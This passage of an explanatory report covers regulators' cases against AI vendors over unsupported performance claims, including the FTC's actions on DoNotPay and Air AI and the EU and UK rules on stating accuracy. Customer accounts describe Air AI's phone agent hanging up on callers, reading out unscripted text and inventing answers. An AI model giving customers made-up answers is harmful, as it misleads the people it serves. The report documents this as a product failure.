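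A few lawyers could have checked this in a few days by reading 50 of the letters, and would probably have noticed if the letters left out essential facts. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the company also needs competent and reliable evidence before it compares any of its online services to a lawyer or another professional, so the restriction would also cover an "AI accountant".

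Air AI's promises were closer to those of today's agent vendors. It sold "conversational AI" that could supposedly hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes and do the whole job of a full-time employee. *Federal Trade Commission v. Air Ai Technologies, Inc* (2025) reproduces a slide from one of the company's marketing videos. The slide compared the AI with an average sales representative and promised that the AI "never fails to deliver consistent performance". It gave sources for its figures about human staff, but none for its claims about the AI.

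Taken literally, that promise means a pass^k of 100% for every k, so one failed call disproves it. The FTC alleges that some customers never got the software, and that for others it often couldn't place calls, schedule appointments, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. The FTC also describes a customer who spent months building a test agent for a construction company. The agent read out parts of the script that weren't meant to be spoken, hung up on people and invented answers.

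Most of the FTC's case concerned promises about earnings and refunds. It alleged that Air AI had used false promises to take about $19 million from customers, many of them small businesses. In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, nearly all of it suspended because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They are to pay $50,000. The proposed order, which needs a judge's signature to take effect, bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without evidence.

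Air AI told customers who doubted its software's performance that they could get their money back, which made the purchase seem safe. A refund guarantee isn't evidence that an agent works, and it is worthless if the vendor has no money left when customers claim it.

### What the settlements can't show

The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof at trial. A company may settle because settling costs less than mounting a defence, particularly when the regulator asks for no money. None of these settlements proves that the company intended to deceive anyone. The SEC's case against Presto, for instance, rested on a provision that requires only negligence.

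Some of the facts are still well supported. The students' results for Workado's model were public, and Presto itself disclosed how much it depended on remote workers. The evidence about the quality of Air AI's software comes mainly from customers' experiences, which can show that it failed badly for some of them but not how often it failed overall. Pieces disputes the central allegation against it.

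Five cases also can't show how common false reliability claims are. Regulators choose cases that they can prove and that seem worth their time. Workado had relied on published results that contradicted its advertising, and Presto's executives had put their doubts in writing. None of the cases was about a vendor that presented pass@k as an ordinary success rate or used a benchmark with a faulty answer key. Such practices may be rare, but they would also be much harder for an investigator to find and explain to a judge. The lack of a case against a vendor is therefore not evidence that a regulator has checked its claims.

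### Duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act will require some vendors to state how accurate their systems are, whether or not they advertise accuracy. Article 15 covers AI that the law classes as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

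The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Most agents that answer customers' questions or approve expenses will not be classed as high-risk.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify a number of test runs. A provider could declare 85% accuracy and comply, if that is appropriate for the system's purpose. Buyers will at least get a figure and the name of the metric, which few of the customer-service agent vendors Jovanović surveyed supplied. Buyers will still have to ask which tasks the provider used.

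The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents to deal with consumers. A business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The regulator tells businesses to make sure their agents follow consumer law, keep checking how the agents perform and fix problems quickly. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law.

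A retailer whose agent refuses refunds that customers are legally owed therefore can't defend itself by pointing to the vendor's advertised 99%. It has good reason to test the agent before using it and to negotiate who pays if the agent breaks the law. The guidance doesn't cover how vendors should prove a success rate to business customers. The UK's advertising code is closer to the American rule because it requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

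### Whether enforcement is too slow or too strict

The table lists the earliest date in the case files when each company was making the kind of claim in dispute. Critics who find enforcement too slow can cite these dates.

| Company | Making such claims by | Outcome | Money to be paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto | November 2021 | Order, January 2025 | None |
| DoNotPay | January 2022 | Final order, January 2025 | $193,000 |
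| Workado | November 2022 | Final order, August 2025 | None |
| Air AI | February 2023 | Proposed order, March 2026 | $50,000 |
| Pieces | August 2023 | Settlement, September 2024 | None |

Four of the five cases took nearly three years or longer to reach an order. At Fin's 2025 pace, an agent would go through more than 600 updates in three years, so the order would concern a product that no longer existed in the same form. By the time of the SEC's order, Presto hardly existed as a business. Presto (2025) had announced a week earlier that a group of investors had bought its assets at auction. The sums, such as TRUSTe's $200,000, are also small enough for a cynical vendor to treat as a cost of doing business.

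The opposite complaint is that regulators may punish companies for failing to meet a standard that nobody has defined. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the meaning of "competent and reliable evidence" for AI performance is still developing, so a small vendor can't look up whether 200 test runs are enough. The article also quotes two Republican FTC commissioners. Andrew Ferguson, who soon afterwards became chair, warned that regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle". Melissa Holyoak cautioned against "misguided enforcement actions" but also promised to stop companies from making false or unsubstantiated claims.

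The FTC still pursues companies over what they say their AI can do, although it has dropped a case over what customers might do with an AI tool. In December 2025, it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, saying that the complaint had been legally inadequate and the order burdened AI innovation. The case did not concern how well the tool worked. Besides the Air AI settlement, the FTC's 2026 actions over AI claims include orders over marketing for a supposed AI "listening" service. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that the orders put Cox Media Group under 20 years of oversight.

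The FTC's complaints against Workado and DoNotPay allege that the companies had done no relevant testing of the claims they advertised, not that they had run too few tests. This weakens the worry that the substantiation rule is too strict. The rule also lets a small vendor make a narrower claim. If its agent handled 183 of 200 randomly chosen order queries correctly last month, it can advertise exactly that. A legal minimum of, say, 95% accuracy would be much harder on small vendors, and it would make little sense across jobs as different as drafting emails and paying invoices.

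Delay is the more serious problem for buyers, because an order that arrives three years later can't help them decide what to buy now. They can get some of the substantiation rule's protection sooner by writing it into the contract. The vendor would warrant that it had evidence for each performance figure on the day it made the claim, attach that evidence, and let the buyer cancel for a refund if the evidence doesn't exist. Agreeing to these terms carries very little risk for a vendor that has properly tested its figures.
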